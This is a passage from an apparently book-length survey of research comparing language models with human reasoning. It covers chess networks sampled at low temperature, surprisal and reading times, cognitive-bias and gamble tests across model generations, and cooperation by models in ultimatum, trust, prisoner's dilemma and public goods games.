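Jiao and colleagues had to alter a network to get better moves from it, whereas Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, changed only the temperature, the setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answer. They trained networks on written records of Lichess games, with a maximum player rating of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks learned only to predict the next character in a list of moves, without seeing a board or receiving a reward for winning. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

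At a temperature of 1, none of the networks played better than the best players it had learned from. At 0.001, where a network nearly always plays the move it gives the highest probability, the networks that learned only from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of around 1500. The network that learned from players rated up to 1500 didn't exceed that rating.

The failure at a temperature of 1 is mathematically expected. If every player is equally represented in every position, a perfect predictor's choices are an average of theirs, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best player's. Choosing the most likely move works differently because it amounts to a vote among the players.

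Suppose three players each know one kind of position perfectly and choose at random among four moves in the other two kinds. If the three kinds are equally common, each player finds the best move half the time. When their choices are pooled, the best move in every position has a probability of 1/2 and each of the others has a probability of 1/6. A network that samples moves at random from the pool also finds the best move half the time, but one that picks the most likely move always finds it.

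In the real games, the lower temperature helped most in a small number of positions. It raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak player often plays reasonably well until making one serious blunder that not all other players would make.

The researchers think the network limited to 1500 failed because its players' mistakes were too similar. A player rated 1000 may play much like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who makes random slips. In common positions, the moves in the training games became less varied as the rating limit rose, which supports this explanation, but only weakly, because there were just three networks. All three were the same size and played without seeing the board, and both successful ones ended up near 1500, so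 that may be about as well as such networks can play.

The experiment shows that a network can lose many human errors without further training. The network limited to 1000 had the same weights at both temperatures, so neither its knowledge nor anything we might call its goals had changed. But a vote wouldn't remove base-rate neglect, because most people share it, so a model that solves the cab problem must have learned to do so another way, perhaps from textbooks or answer keys. Zhang and colleagues say that low temperatures remove errors, and that they have no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

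### When better prediction of text makes a worse model of readers

A network can also become less human-like without correcting any mistake. People read more slowly at words they don't expect. A language model's log loss on a single word, which linguists call surprisal, is higher when the model gave that word a lower probability. If a model's predictions roughly match people's, its surprisal should help predict where readers slow down.

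Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested this with 17 models from three families. They used the reading times of 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace, and the eye movements of 10 people reading newspaper editorials. They first predicted the times from simple features such as word length and position in the sentence, then measured how much each model's surprisal improved the predictions. In every family, and for both kinds of text, the smallest model helped most and each larger one helped less. Earlier studies, many using simpler kinds of model, had mostly found that models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better.

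The larger models particularly underestimated how long people spent on nouns, adjectives and names. Oh and Schuler suggest that these models have memorised so much text that they predict words most readers don't expect. A model might have been trained on enough text about a minor politician to predict her surname after her first name, for example, while most people would slow down at it.

In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh (2023) varied both model size and the amount of training text. Most models fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens (words or parts of words), and their predictions then moved away from human expectations. This points to the amount of training text as the main cause. An earlier comparison by Oh and Schuler seems to conflict with this, because OPT models fitted better than GPT-2 models of the same size despite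 learning from roughly twelve times as much text. But the two families also learned from different collections of text, so the later experiment, which varied the amount deliberately, is the better test. All 17 models in the earlier study date from 2022 or before, and developers have since changed the training data and methods.

Stopping training early would be one way to bring a model's expectations closer to a reader's, and limiting its memory is another. Oh and Schuler cite Kuribayashi and colleagues' finding that models underestimated reading times by less when they could see only a little of the preceding text. Both methods take away something that helps a model predict text, whereas Dziwniel and Lu made their chess network more human-like by giving it more information.

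Surprisal measures how improbable a word is under the model's own predictions. None of the reading experiments tested whether a model could predict what a typical reader would expect. A large model might do this well even though its own predictions differ from a typical reader's, much as Maia-2 can predict a beginner's blunder while still representing the threat the beginner missed.

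## Bias tests on successive language models

Researchers can give older and newer models the questions psychologists use to test people for biases. These questions are the closest substitute for a scored record of ordinary human reasoning, which nobody has, comparable to the one a chess program can produce by scoring every human move.

One early comparison used two kinds of trick question. Cognitive-reflection problems, such as the bat and the ball, have a tempting wrong answer. Semantic illusions contain a false detail that readers tend to miss. For instance, many people say two when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the story is about Noah. Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski found in 2023 that intuitive errors on such questions appeared as models grew larger, then mostly disappeared in later chat models such as ChatGPT (recounted in Chandramouli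 and Gernand, 2026, *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*).

The shuttlecock puzzle suggests why this might happen. The tempting answer takes one step of calculation and the right answer takes two, so an improving model may learn to reach the tempting one before the right one. But both kinds of trick question have a correct answer, so the comparison covers only beliefs, not values.

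### Better beliefs, more human preferences

Bini and colleagues tested preferences as well, with six preference-based questions and ten belief-based ones. They chose three models from each of four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama): a large one, a smaller one of about the same generation and an older one. All twelve models date from 2022 to 2024. The researchers asked each model every question 100 times and classed each answer as rational, human-like (matching the usual human departure from rationality) or neither.

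The belief questions included tests of base-rate neglect, overconfidence and the gambler's fallacy (the idea that a run of heads makes tails more likely). Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten rationally, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five rationally and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro only two. On the preference questions, however, larger and newer models tended to answer more like humans. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six, compared with three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2.

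Across the four families, the newer large models were 41 percentage points more likely than the older ones to answer a belief question rationally. On preference questions, they were 23 points less likely to give a rational answer and 27 points more likely to give a human-like one.

For the large models' answers to the preference questions, the first figure below is the percentage that were human-like and the second is the percentage that were rational. Where both are 0, none of the answers were human-like or rational.

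| Human tendency | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling with losses but not with gains | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Weighing losses more heavily than gains | 0 / 100 | 66 / 34 | 88 / 12 | 0 / 100 |
| Giving small chances too much weight | 0 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 28 |
| Judging one choice apart from the rest | 81 / 19 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
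| Preferring known odds to unknown ones | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Growing impatient when a reward is near | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 93 / 7 |

Most of these figures are at or near 0 or 100, so asking each question 100 times adds little information, and the preference trend depends on only six questions. A different six might have given a weaker trend or none. The size comparison is also shaky for OpenAI's models. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, and GPT-4o scores slightly higher than GPT-4 on a standard test of knowledge.

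Bini and colleagues suggest that human feedback explains the results on preferences and that more data and computing power explain the results on beliefs, but these are conjectures about models that are now old. One of their findings may be relevant to newer models that developers have trained to reason at length before answering. They asked each model to label its reasoning as intuitive or analytical, and on preference questions, answers labeled analytical were about 40 percentage points more likely to be rational. However, a model's label for its own reasoning is weak evidence of how it reasoned.

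### Gambles and reasoning models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States choices between two gambles. They used three pairs of gambles, each with a gain version and a loss version. Some questions stated the payoffs and probabilities. Others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option and left the chooser to work out the odds. The researchers compared the answers with those of an imaginary agent called *economicus*, which always takes the option with the higher average payoff.

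The main measure is a correlation, which is 1 if two choosers' answers rise and fall together across the questions and 0 if they are unrelated. Three leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with *economicus*. The four leading conversational models were all below 0.5.

Neither group of models was much like people. The conversational model Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42. People's correlation with *economicus* was only 0.14, though Ge and colleagues think this is probably because the gambles they picked were ones where people tend to depart from it. So a conversational model's distance from *economicus* doesn't show that it is close to us.

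Lists of past payoffs made every leading model behave less like *Homo economicus* and more like people. The shift was large in the conversational models and mostly small in the reasoning models.

To find out what separates the two groups, Ge and colleagues compared conversational and reasoning versions of the same open models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. They found similar gaps between the two versions of Qwen3-30B and of Olmo-3-7B. They conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is the key factor.

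The Olmo pair complicates this. Its developers built the conversational version from an early version of the reasoning model that had already been trained on worked examples of reasoning. When the question stated the odds, that early version chose almost exactly like a payoff maximiser, but the conversational version didn't. Training on worked examples is therefore not enough to make a model choose this way. Later training can undo the effect, or a model may have to reason before it answers.

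*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the last possibility. It tested whether models' choices obey four axioms of expected utility theory, including transitivity, which rules out circular preferences, and independence, which Savage's choices broke. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering obeyed the axioms more often than models that didn't.

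Tak and colleagues then studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in detail. Although nobody had told it to maximise its average winnings, it switched from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff overtook the sure sum. It weighted outcomes by their stated probabilities, treated each extra dollar as worth about the same as the last, and showed little sign of loss aversion.

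### Whether avoiding risk is a mistake

A model that moves towards *economicus* may have stopped making mistakes or become indifferent to risk. One of Ge and colleagues' pairs of options is $3,500 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $5,000. The gamble pays $4,000 on average, so *economicus* takes it.

But the sure sum can be the better choice for someone who dislikes risk, as it was for the player with 60 coins, and this can depend on how much money she already has. Suppose a woman with the same attitude to money has $2,000. The gamble is worth about as much to her as having a total of $5,449 for certain, and the sure sum would leave her with $5,500, so she should take the sure sum. If she had $10,000 instead, the gamble would be worth about as much as having $13,832, and the sure sum would leave her with $13,500, so she should gamble. Expected utility theory allows both answers, and it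 is hard to say which one applies to a language model, which has no savings.

The main problem with using *economicus* as the standard is that it is risk-neutral, and rationality doesn't require risk neutrality. If a newer model takes the gamble where its predecessor took the $3,500, the change may reflect a different preference rather than a corrected bias.

But risk aversion doesn't justify every departure from *economicus*. Another pair of options is a 33 percent chance of $100 or a 34 percent chance of $96. If she has $2,000, the same woman should choose the chance of $100, as *economicus* does, although the averages differ by only 36 cents, so a wrong choice would hardly matter. Risk aversion also doesn't justify changing an answer when the two options swap places on the page. The leading conversational models often did this and the reasoning models rarely did, which is an improvement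 whatever the chooser wants.

Bini and colleagues define "rational" differently. On Kahneman and Tversky's pair of problems that begin with a gift of $1,000 or $2,000, they count a model as rational only if it takes the certain option both times. They would class a model that took the coin toss both times as "neither", though enjoying risk is consistent with expected utility theory. A cautious model can therefore do well on this question and badly on Ge and colleagues' choice between $3,500 and the gamble.

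Ge and colleagues tried to separate taste for risk from plain inconsistency by fitting a choice model with four adjustable numbers. In it, a prize of x dollars is worth x^σ, so a σ of 1 means neutrality to risk and a lower σ means aversion to it. A second number, γ, measures how far the chooser distorts probabilities, with 1 meaning not at all. The chance of choosing option A is then

1 / (1 + e^(−βD))

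where D is how much more A is worth to the chooser than B. If β is large, the chooser nearly always takes the option it values more. If β is near zero, it might as well toss a coin. The model has one β for gains and another for losses. For questions that stated the odds, the results for the leading models and for people were:

| | σ | β for gains | β for losses | Correlation between fitted and actual choices |
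| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning models | 0.81–0.87 | 815–1000 | 711–857 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Conversational models | 0.79–0.93 | 27–221 | 0.01–244 | 0.55–0.87 |
| People | 0.87 | 96 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

The formula describes reasoning models almost perfectly but conversational models much less well. With lists of past payoffs, the correlations were 0.94 to 0.98 for reasoning models, 0.45 to 0.58 for conversational models and 0.53 for people.

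Going by the table, people and reasoning models have nearly the same taste for risk, but people are much less consistent. However, Ge and colleagues also fitted a more standard version of the formula, with a single β and a separate number for loss aversion. It fit the choices about as well, but gave people a σ of 0.04, which means extreme aversion to risk. They prefer the version in the table because the standard one can't distinguish β from loss aversion when every outcome is a loss. They also warn against reading much into the exact values. This is a small, real example of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, where the same behaviour fits more than one combination of wants and mistakes.

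The low β for people may also reflect disagreement among them, because Ge and colleagues pool their 360 participants into a single chooser. If half of them firmly preferred the sure sum and half firmly preferred the gamble, the pool would look like one person who couldn't decide. Repeated answers from one model don't have this problem, so pooling may explain part of the gap in consistency between people and reasoning models.

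### Two descriptions of the same outcome

A framing test avoids most of this difficulty, because no taste for risk can justify switching options when only the description has changed.

Ge and colleagues report that framing barely affects reasoning models, but their two versions of a question describe different outcomes. In one, the chooser picks between a certain gain of $3,500 and an 80 percent chance of winning $5,000. In the other, the same amounts are losses. Anyone who picks one option for gains and the other for losses gets full marks on their measure. *Economicus* does this, and so does a typical person, who takes the certain gain but gambles to avoid the certain loss. A risk-averse person who takes the certain option both times gets the lowest possible mark. That may be why people scored as less sensitive to framing than conversational models, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues.

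Chandramouli and Gernand described the same outcomes as either gains or losses. In one of their four scenarios, an outbreak threatens 600 people. The safe programme is described as either saving 200 for certain or letting 400 die for certain, and the risky one has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. All six models they tested without a reasoning step chose the safe option less often when the wording was about losses. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick.

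They also let the models read up to four cards with more details about the options before choosing. The gap usually shrank, though it seldom fell reliably below 10 points, and GPT-4o-mini's grew from 60 points with no cards to 66 with four. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so a smaller gap may mean only that the models had been pushed towards the safe option. Chandramouli and Gernand left out reasoning models, citing Ge and colleagues' finding that framing hardly affects them. Because of how Ge and colleagues measured the effect, their finding doesn't establish whether a reasoning model would give the same answer to both versions of the outbreak problem.

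Bini and colleagues' finding that newer models have more human preferences doesn't seem to hold for reasoning models' attitudes to risk, which are much closer to those of *economicus* than conversational models' are. But Ge and colleagues found that larger open models usually resembled both people and *economicus* more than smaller ones did, so the part of Bini and colleagues' finding about size may be partly true.

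Preferring known odds is an exception. All four large models that Bini and colleagues tested chose the known odds every time. Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a bet with a known 50 percent chance of winning or the same bet with unknown odds, and it still strongly preferred the known odds after reasoning. Choosing the known odds once is not inconsistent, since the chooser may suspect that the unknown odds are worse. The preference becomes inconsistent when someone prefers the known odds both for a bet on red and for a bet on black, because red and black can't both be the less likely colour.

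A reasoning model's risk neutrality also seems to be a default that a prompt can override. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. When they told it to act angry, it took gambles worth less on average than the sure sum. This fits the idea that a model's choices depend partly on the role it is playing. Its default attitude to risk still matters, because most people who ask it for advice won't assign it a mood.

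None of these tests cover the newest models. In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand tested models from 2024 and 2025. The newest model in Ge and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1, dates from late 2025.

### Questions the models may have seen before

Famous test questions appear all over the internet, usually with a discussion of the answers. Bini and colleagues used the psychologists' own questions, so the models they tested may have been trained on some of them.

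Recognition could even produce the pattern they found. Textbooks give the correct answer when they discuss base-rate neglect, but tend to report what most people chose when they discuss choices between gambles. A model that had learned from both kinds of discussion would look rational about beliefs and human about preferences, even without training on human feedback.

One of their experiments fits this suspicion. For three questions about gambles, they added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings to the prompt, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described. Rational answers became about 29 points less common, and human-like ones about 20 points more common, than when they only told the models to act as rational investors. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload, but the summary may instead have reminded the models of the textbook answers.

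Their forecasting task counts against recognition as the whole explanation. They simulated 600 new series of numbers in which each value depends on the one before:

next value = ρ × current value + a random shock

If ρ is near 1, a high value tends to stay high for a while, and if it is 0, the last value doesn't help predict the next. People forecast as though ρ were higher than it is, and so did three smaller models. The forecasts of three large models implied roughly the right ρ, but these models also overestimated it when forecasting five steps ahead. No model could have memorised these series.

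An easier precaution is to change the numbers so that the famous answer becomes wrong. If half the city's cabs are Blue and the witness, who is right 80 percent of the time, identifies the guilty cab as Blue, the probability that it was Blue is 80 percent. A model that still answers 41 percent has recalled the answer to the original problem instead of solving the new one. Ge and colleagues took a milder version of this precaution by writing gambles that resemble the classic ones without copying them.

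Wording can matter a great deal even when the numbers don't change. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario. Without cards, the size of the framing gap varied between the three wordings by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. With cards, most of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak scenario in which 400 people will die, which closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's famous problem. That resemblance may explain the result, or the mention of deaths may. Either way, a test using only that scenario would have given a misleading picture of both models.

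### Errors that remain, and errors people don't make

Larger surveys still find considerable bias. Knipper and colleagues used 220 scenarios to collect 2.8 million answers from 45 models, and average rates of biased answers ranged from 17.8 to 57.3 percent. Larger models tended to be less biased. More detailed prompts reduced most biases but made models more likely to attribute a person's behaviour to character when circumstances might explain it. Reasoning training did not guarantee less bias. QwQ-32B-preview, a reasoning model, gave biased answers about 29 percent of the time, slightly more than the conversational model phi-4 at 26 percent.

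These rates depend on what counts as bias, and some of the scoring is doubtful. In one illustration, Knipper and colleagues describe an electrician and a therapist, one wearing overalls and boots and the other wearing dress trousers and a shirt. They count it as biased to guess that the therapist is the one in dress trousers, because either person is equally likely to be the therapist. But electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so once we see the clothes, Bayes' law favours the "biased" guess. A model that reasoned better could score worse on an item like this.

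*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three conversational models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, by comparing each model's answers with and without a possible trigger for bias. Triggers such as an irrelevant number shifted judgments by only 3 to 8 points on a 100-point scale. The order of the options mattered far more. When the models compared two items, their choice depended on the order 30 to 66 percent of the time. On opinion questions, they chose the first option 77 to 79 percent of the time, whereas chance would give about 37 percent. Prompts designed to reduce bias helped a lot with the opinion questions but made the judgments slightly less accurate.

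Huang and colleagues also reduced biased answers in the two open models, Llama and Qwen, by 26 to 32 percent by altering their internal activity as they answered. Llama's performance on 25 other tests hardly changed, but Qwen's fell by up to 19 points when the researchers targeted biases of judgment. Since a model can lose a bias and become worse at other things, a lost bias isn't necessarily a sign of better reasoning.

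Some of the models' errors differ from those people usually make. Claude 3 Opus never gave the rational answer to Bini and colleagues' base-rate question, and it gave the usual human answer only 10 percent of the time. In the forecasting task, telling the large models the exact form of the process made their forecasts more biased, but the same information makes no difference to people's forecasts. Chandramouli and Gernand also cite a 2024 study by Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi, who found that models' mistakes on such tasks were very inconsistent and mostly unlike people's.

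Reasoning doesn't remove all of these oddities. Unlike the students who owned mugs, Qwen3-4B would sell things it owned for less than it would pay for them. Tak and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may have taught models to quote fair prices. Qwen3-4B also required less compensation for longer waits, whereas people want more. The larger Qwen3-8B didn't do this, so the cause may be the smaller model's limited ability rather than unusual values.

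A test for only the human bias would miss errors like these. Qwen3-4B doesn't overvalue what it owns, so the result would be counted as a lost bias, even though the model's buying and selling prices differ in the opposite direction from people's.

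## Ultimatum, dictator, trust and public goods games

The gambles in the bias tests affect only the chooser, but a person who refuses a stranger's offer of one dollar out of ten also costs the stranger the other nine. Economists have long studied such choices with a few simple games played for money, and researchers now give the same games to language models.

### The rules and how people play

The table below shows what a selfish player would do if she expected everyone else to be selfish too, next to what people do on average. The human averages are benchmarks used in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) and *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026). Most come from reviews of many earlier experiments.

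| Game | Rules | Selfish play | Average human play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ultimatum | A proposer offers a responder part of a sum. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. | Offer as little as possible, accept anything | Offer 40%, refuse 16% of offers |
| Dictator | One player divides a sum and the other has no say. | Keep everything | Give 28% |
| Trust | A sender gives a receiver some of her money. It triples on the way, and the receiver returns as much as he likes. | Send nothing, return nothing | Send 50%, return 37% of what is available |
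| Prisoner's dilemma | Two players each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. | Defect | Cooperate 37% of the time when playing once |
| Public goods | Four players each have 20 tokens and can put some in a pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player. | Contribute nothing | Contribute half at first, about 15% by the tenth round |

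In the trust game, a selfish receiver keeps all the money because he gains nothing by returning it, and a selfish sender who foresees this sends nothing. In the public goods game, a player who contributes a token gets back only 0.4, but the group as a whole gets 1.6. If all four players contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20.

"Average human play" means the play of the people economists happened to recruit. As Bin Tareaf points out, these participants were mostly at universities in Europe, North America and Israel, and ultimatum offers and refusals vary a lot between cultures.

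### Why a consistent player might refuse money

The selfish predictions describe *homo economicus*, which is both consistent and selfish, so it is easy to mistake any departure from them for a failure of reason. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt separated the two by describing a player who is consistent but dislikes inequality:

utility = own payoff − a × (how far she is behind) − b × (how far she is ahead)

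Here *a* measures how much she minds having less than the other player, and *b* measures how much she minds having more. If both are zero, she cares only about her own payoff, as *homo economicus* does.

Suppose someone offers her s dollars out of 10, where s is less than 5. If she accepts, the other player keeps 10 − s, which puts her behind by 10 − 2s, so her utility is s − a(10 − 2s). If she refuses, both get nothing and her utility is 0. She should therefore refuse when s is less than a(10 − 2s), or equivalently when

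s < 10a / (1 + 2a)

If a is 1, she refuses any offer below $3.33. An a just above 1/8 is enough for her to refuse $1, which means that being a dollar behind bothers her slightly more than losing 12.5 cents would.

Her refusal is therefore no proof of irrationality. She would be inconsistent if she accepted $2 and refused $3 in the same circumstances, because no value of a allows that. (The formula is a simplification. It considers only the final amounts, so it can't describe someone who refuses an unfair split from a person but takes the same split from a coin toss.)

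Generous offers don't prove generosity either. A selfish proposer who must offer whole dollars and knows that the responder's a is 1 should offer $4, which is also the average human offer. The dictator game is a better test of generosity because the other player can't refuse.

Behaviour in these games also depends on what a player expects others to do. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma has an a of 1 and a b of 0.6. If the other player cooperates, she prefers to cooperate too, because getting 3 each is worth 3 to her, while getting 5 when he gets nothing is worth 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2. If he defects, she prefers to defect, because getting 1 each is worth 1 to her, while getting nothing when he gets 5 is worth 0 − 1 × 5 = −5. If he cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 8p − 5 to her and defecting is worth p + 1, so she should cooperate only if p is above 6/7, or about 86 percent.

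So she cooperates if she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that he will, and defects if she thinks the chance is 80 percent. Her values are the same in both cases. Likewise, a model that cooperates less than its predecessor may have become more pessimistic about the other player rather than more selfish.

### Twenty-five models in thirty-eight games

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and collected about 827,000 decisions. The prompts described the payoffs in words, labeled the options with neutral letters and stated the number of rounds, which was usually ten.

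The models had similar strategic skills. Affonso describes them as converging, meaning that they resemble each other, not that they became more alike over time. Their scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 in coordination games, where players mostly gain by matching each other's choices. But the range was fairly wide, from 0.54 to 0.90, in games that reward thinking about how others think. In one of these, each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

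Cooperation varied much more, from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These are averages over ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three of the public goods game. (Another of the ten asks players whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded, and it is hard to say which choice is the cooperative one.)

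The trends at OpenAI and Google went in opposite directions:

| Models | Older | Newer | Newest tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o: 50.3% | GPT-4.1: 38.5% | GPT-5: 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | – | GPT-4.1: 15.1% | GPT-5: 1.5% |
| OpenAI, larger | GPT-4.1: 53.7% | GPT-5.3: 23.0% | GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5: 28.5% | Gemini 3: 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | – | Gemini 3: 56.2% | Gemini 3.1: 35.7% |

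Affonso reports a 33-fold decline in cooperation at OpenAI, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano. Each was the smallest model of its generation, but Nano models are smaller than Mini models, so some of the decline may come from size. Size probably doesn't explain all of it, because cooperation also fell steeply from one Mini model to the next. Among OpenAI's larger models, cooperation dropped and then partly recovered. The margins of error for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 overlap, so cooperation may not have fallen between them.

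Anthropic's four larger models each cooperated 69 to 72 percent of the time, and its two small Haiku models about 40 percent. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes more capable models more cooperative, but the larger models and the Haiku models had different opponents. Sixteen models, most of them cheap ones such as Haiku, played one another and simple programs. Nine stronger models played only the programs, and only once in each setting.

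Most models reciprocate, so their opponents matter. In the rounds after the first, Claude Opus 4.6 was responding to cooperation 72 percent of the time and Haiku 4.5 only 50 percent. Opus returned cooperation 93 percent of the time and Haiku 69 percent, while both rarely cooperated after a defection. If Haiku had met cooperation as often as Opus did, these rates imply that it would have cooperated in about 51 percent of the later rounds instead of 37, compared with 68 for Opus. So nearly half of the gap may come from the opponents. (A model that cooperates more also gets more cooperation back, so this calculation is only rough.)

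GPT-5 Nano's low score can't be explained this way, because it cooperated 2.1 percent of the time after cooperation and 1.0 percent after defection. It isn't very good at making money, though it may look like a perfect *homo economicus*. One of the programs, tit-for-tat, starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects against it gets 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, while one who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last gets 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. Defecting every time is the best selfish strategy only if the opponent would defect anyway, and a model that always does it may be repeating the textbook answer.

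### The last round

In the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the other player can no longer retaliate, so a purely selfish player should defect. People usually cooperate about 10 to 20 percent of the time in that round. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time, and that Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell from 54 percent in round nine to 0 in round ten.

Overall, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than the average person, but its behaviour in the last round suggests that it cooperated for strategic reasons. A generous offer in the ultimatum game may also be strategic, made only to avoid a refusal.

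Affonso reads Claude's last-round cooperation as a sign that cooperation may be a terminal value for it, and notes that its written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit. He accepts that the model may instead be disinclined to reason about how the game ends. A habit of returning cooperation would also explain the result. Opus 4.6 cooperated at nearly the same rate in rounds nine and ten, as it would if it followed the same rule in every round regardless of how many were left. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have taken the number of remaining rounds into account to some extent, since its rate fell from 61 to 32 percent.

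A model can also defect at the end out of habit. In one experiment, Bin Tareaf changed the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating always earned more points, whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds, but it defected in 32 percent of final rounds, although defecting could only lower its score. It had presumably learned that players defect at the end of such games. Gemini 3 Pro's drop to zero may have been a calculation or a better-timed version of the same habit.

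### Whether reasoning reduces cooperation

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether models become more selfish when they think longer. The title refers to a debated finding that people who decide quickly in public goods games are more likely to cooperate.

Li and Shirado first had GPT-4o play a single-round public goods game with four players. It could contribute all of its money or none, and the group's contributions were doubled and shared equally among all the players. Over 100 trials, it contributed 96 percent of the time. When they had it reason through 15 steps before deciding, it contributed 33 percent of the time. Five or six steps were enough to produce most of the drop.

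GPT-4o wrote the list of steps itself, which may have affected the result. In one five-step example, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", so a player following the list gets a selfish goal along with extra time to think. The experiment shows that GPT-4o tends to become selfish when it breaks this game into steps, but some of the selfishness may come from how it framed the problem rather than from the reasoning that followed.

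Next they compared four conversational models with reasoning models from the same companies, again with 100 trials each:

| Models compared | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 50% and 42% | 95% and 16% | 96% and 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 47% and 30% | 96% and 3% | 100% and 2% |
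| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 49% and 28% | 3% and 0% | 23% and 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 41% and 32% | 100% and 96% | 99% and 93% |

In every pair, the model with reasoning gave less and cooperated less, but for Claude the drop in cooperation was small. DeepSeek-V3 almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning training, so conversational models aren't always cooperative.

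The conversational models look less like people than the reasoning models do. People give away about 28 percent in the dictator game, and all four reasoning models were closer to that than their conversational counterparts, with DeepSeek-R1 matching it almost exactly. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate about 37 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for o1 and 95 percent for GPT-4o. The human experiments used various sums and payoffs, so the comparison is loose. Still, a model that starts out more generous than people can move towards both *homo economicus* and human behaviour.

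The results on punishment were mixed. When a player could pay to punish someone who had treated a third person badly, GPT-4o did so 98 percent of the time and o1 59 percent, but DeepSeek-R1 did so slightly more often than V3. In the ultimatum game, the smallest share R1 would accept was 22 percent, compared with 10 percent for V3. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, that corresponds to a rise in a from 0.125 to about 0.39. R1 gave less away than V3, but it was also less willing to accept an unfair offer, which *homo economicus* would never refuse.

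Li and Shirado also had groups of four models play ten rounds together. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less too. Nobody retrained GPT-4o during the game, so the drop in its contributions is an example of cooperation falling because of what a player sees others do.

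### Longer games with punishment and trust

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a longer public goods game based on an earlier experiment with people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each to contribute or keep. Before each round, every player chose one of two groups, only one of which let members pay to reward or punish one another. The prompts explained the rules but didn't give the players a goal.

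The four conversational models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while people in the earlier experiment had contributed 18.3. OpenAI's reasoning models contributed less, averaging 5.4 for o1-mini and 9.2 for o1-preview, and both often contributed five tokens or fewer. The reasoning models' contributions were further from people's than the conversational models' were, the opposite of the result in the dictator game.

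More reasoning didn't always lower contributions, however. As o3-mini's reasoning effort was raised from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, which suggests that reasoning doesn't always favour selfishness. At high effort its players were more sharply divided, with many contributing at least 15 tokens and about 30 percent contributing five or fewer.

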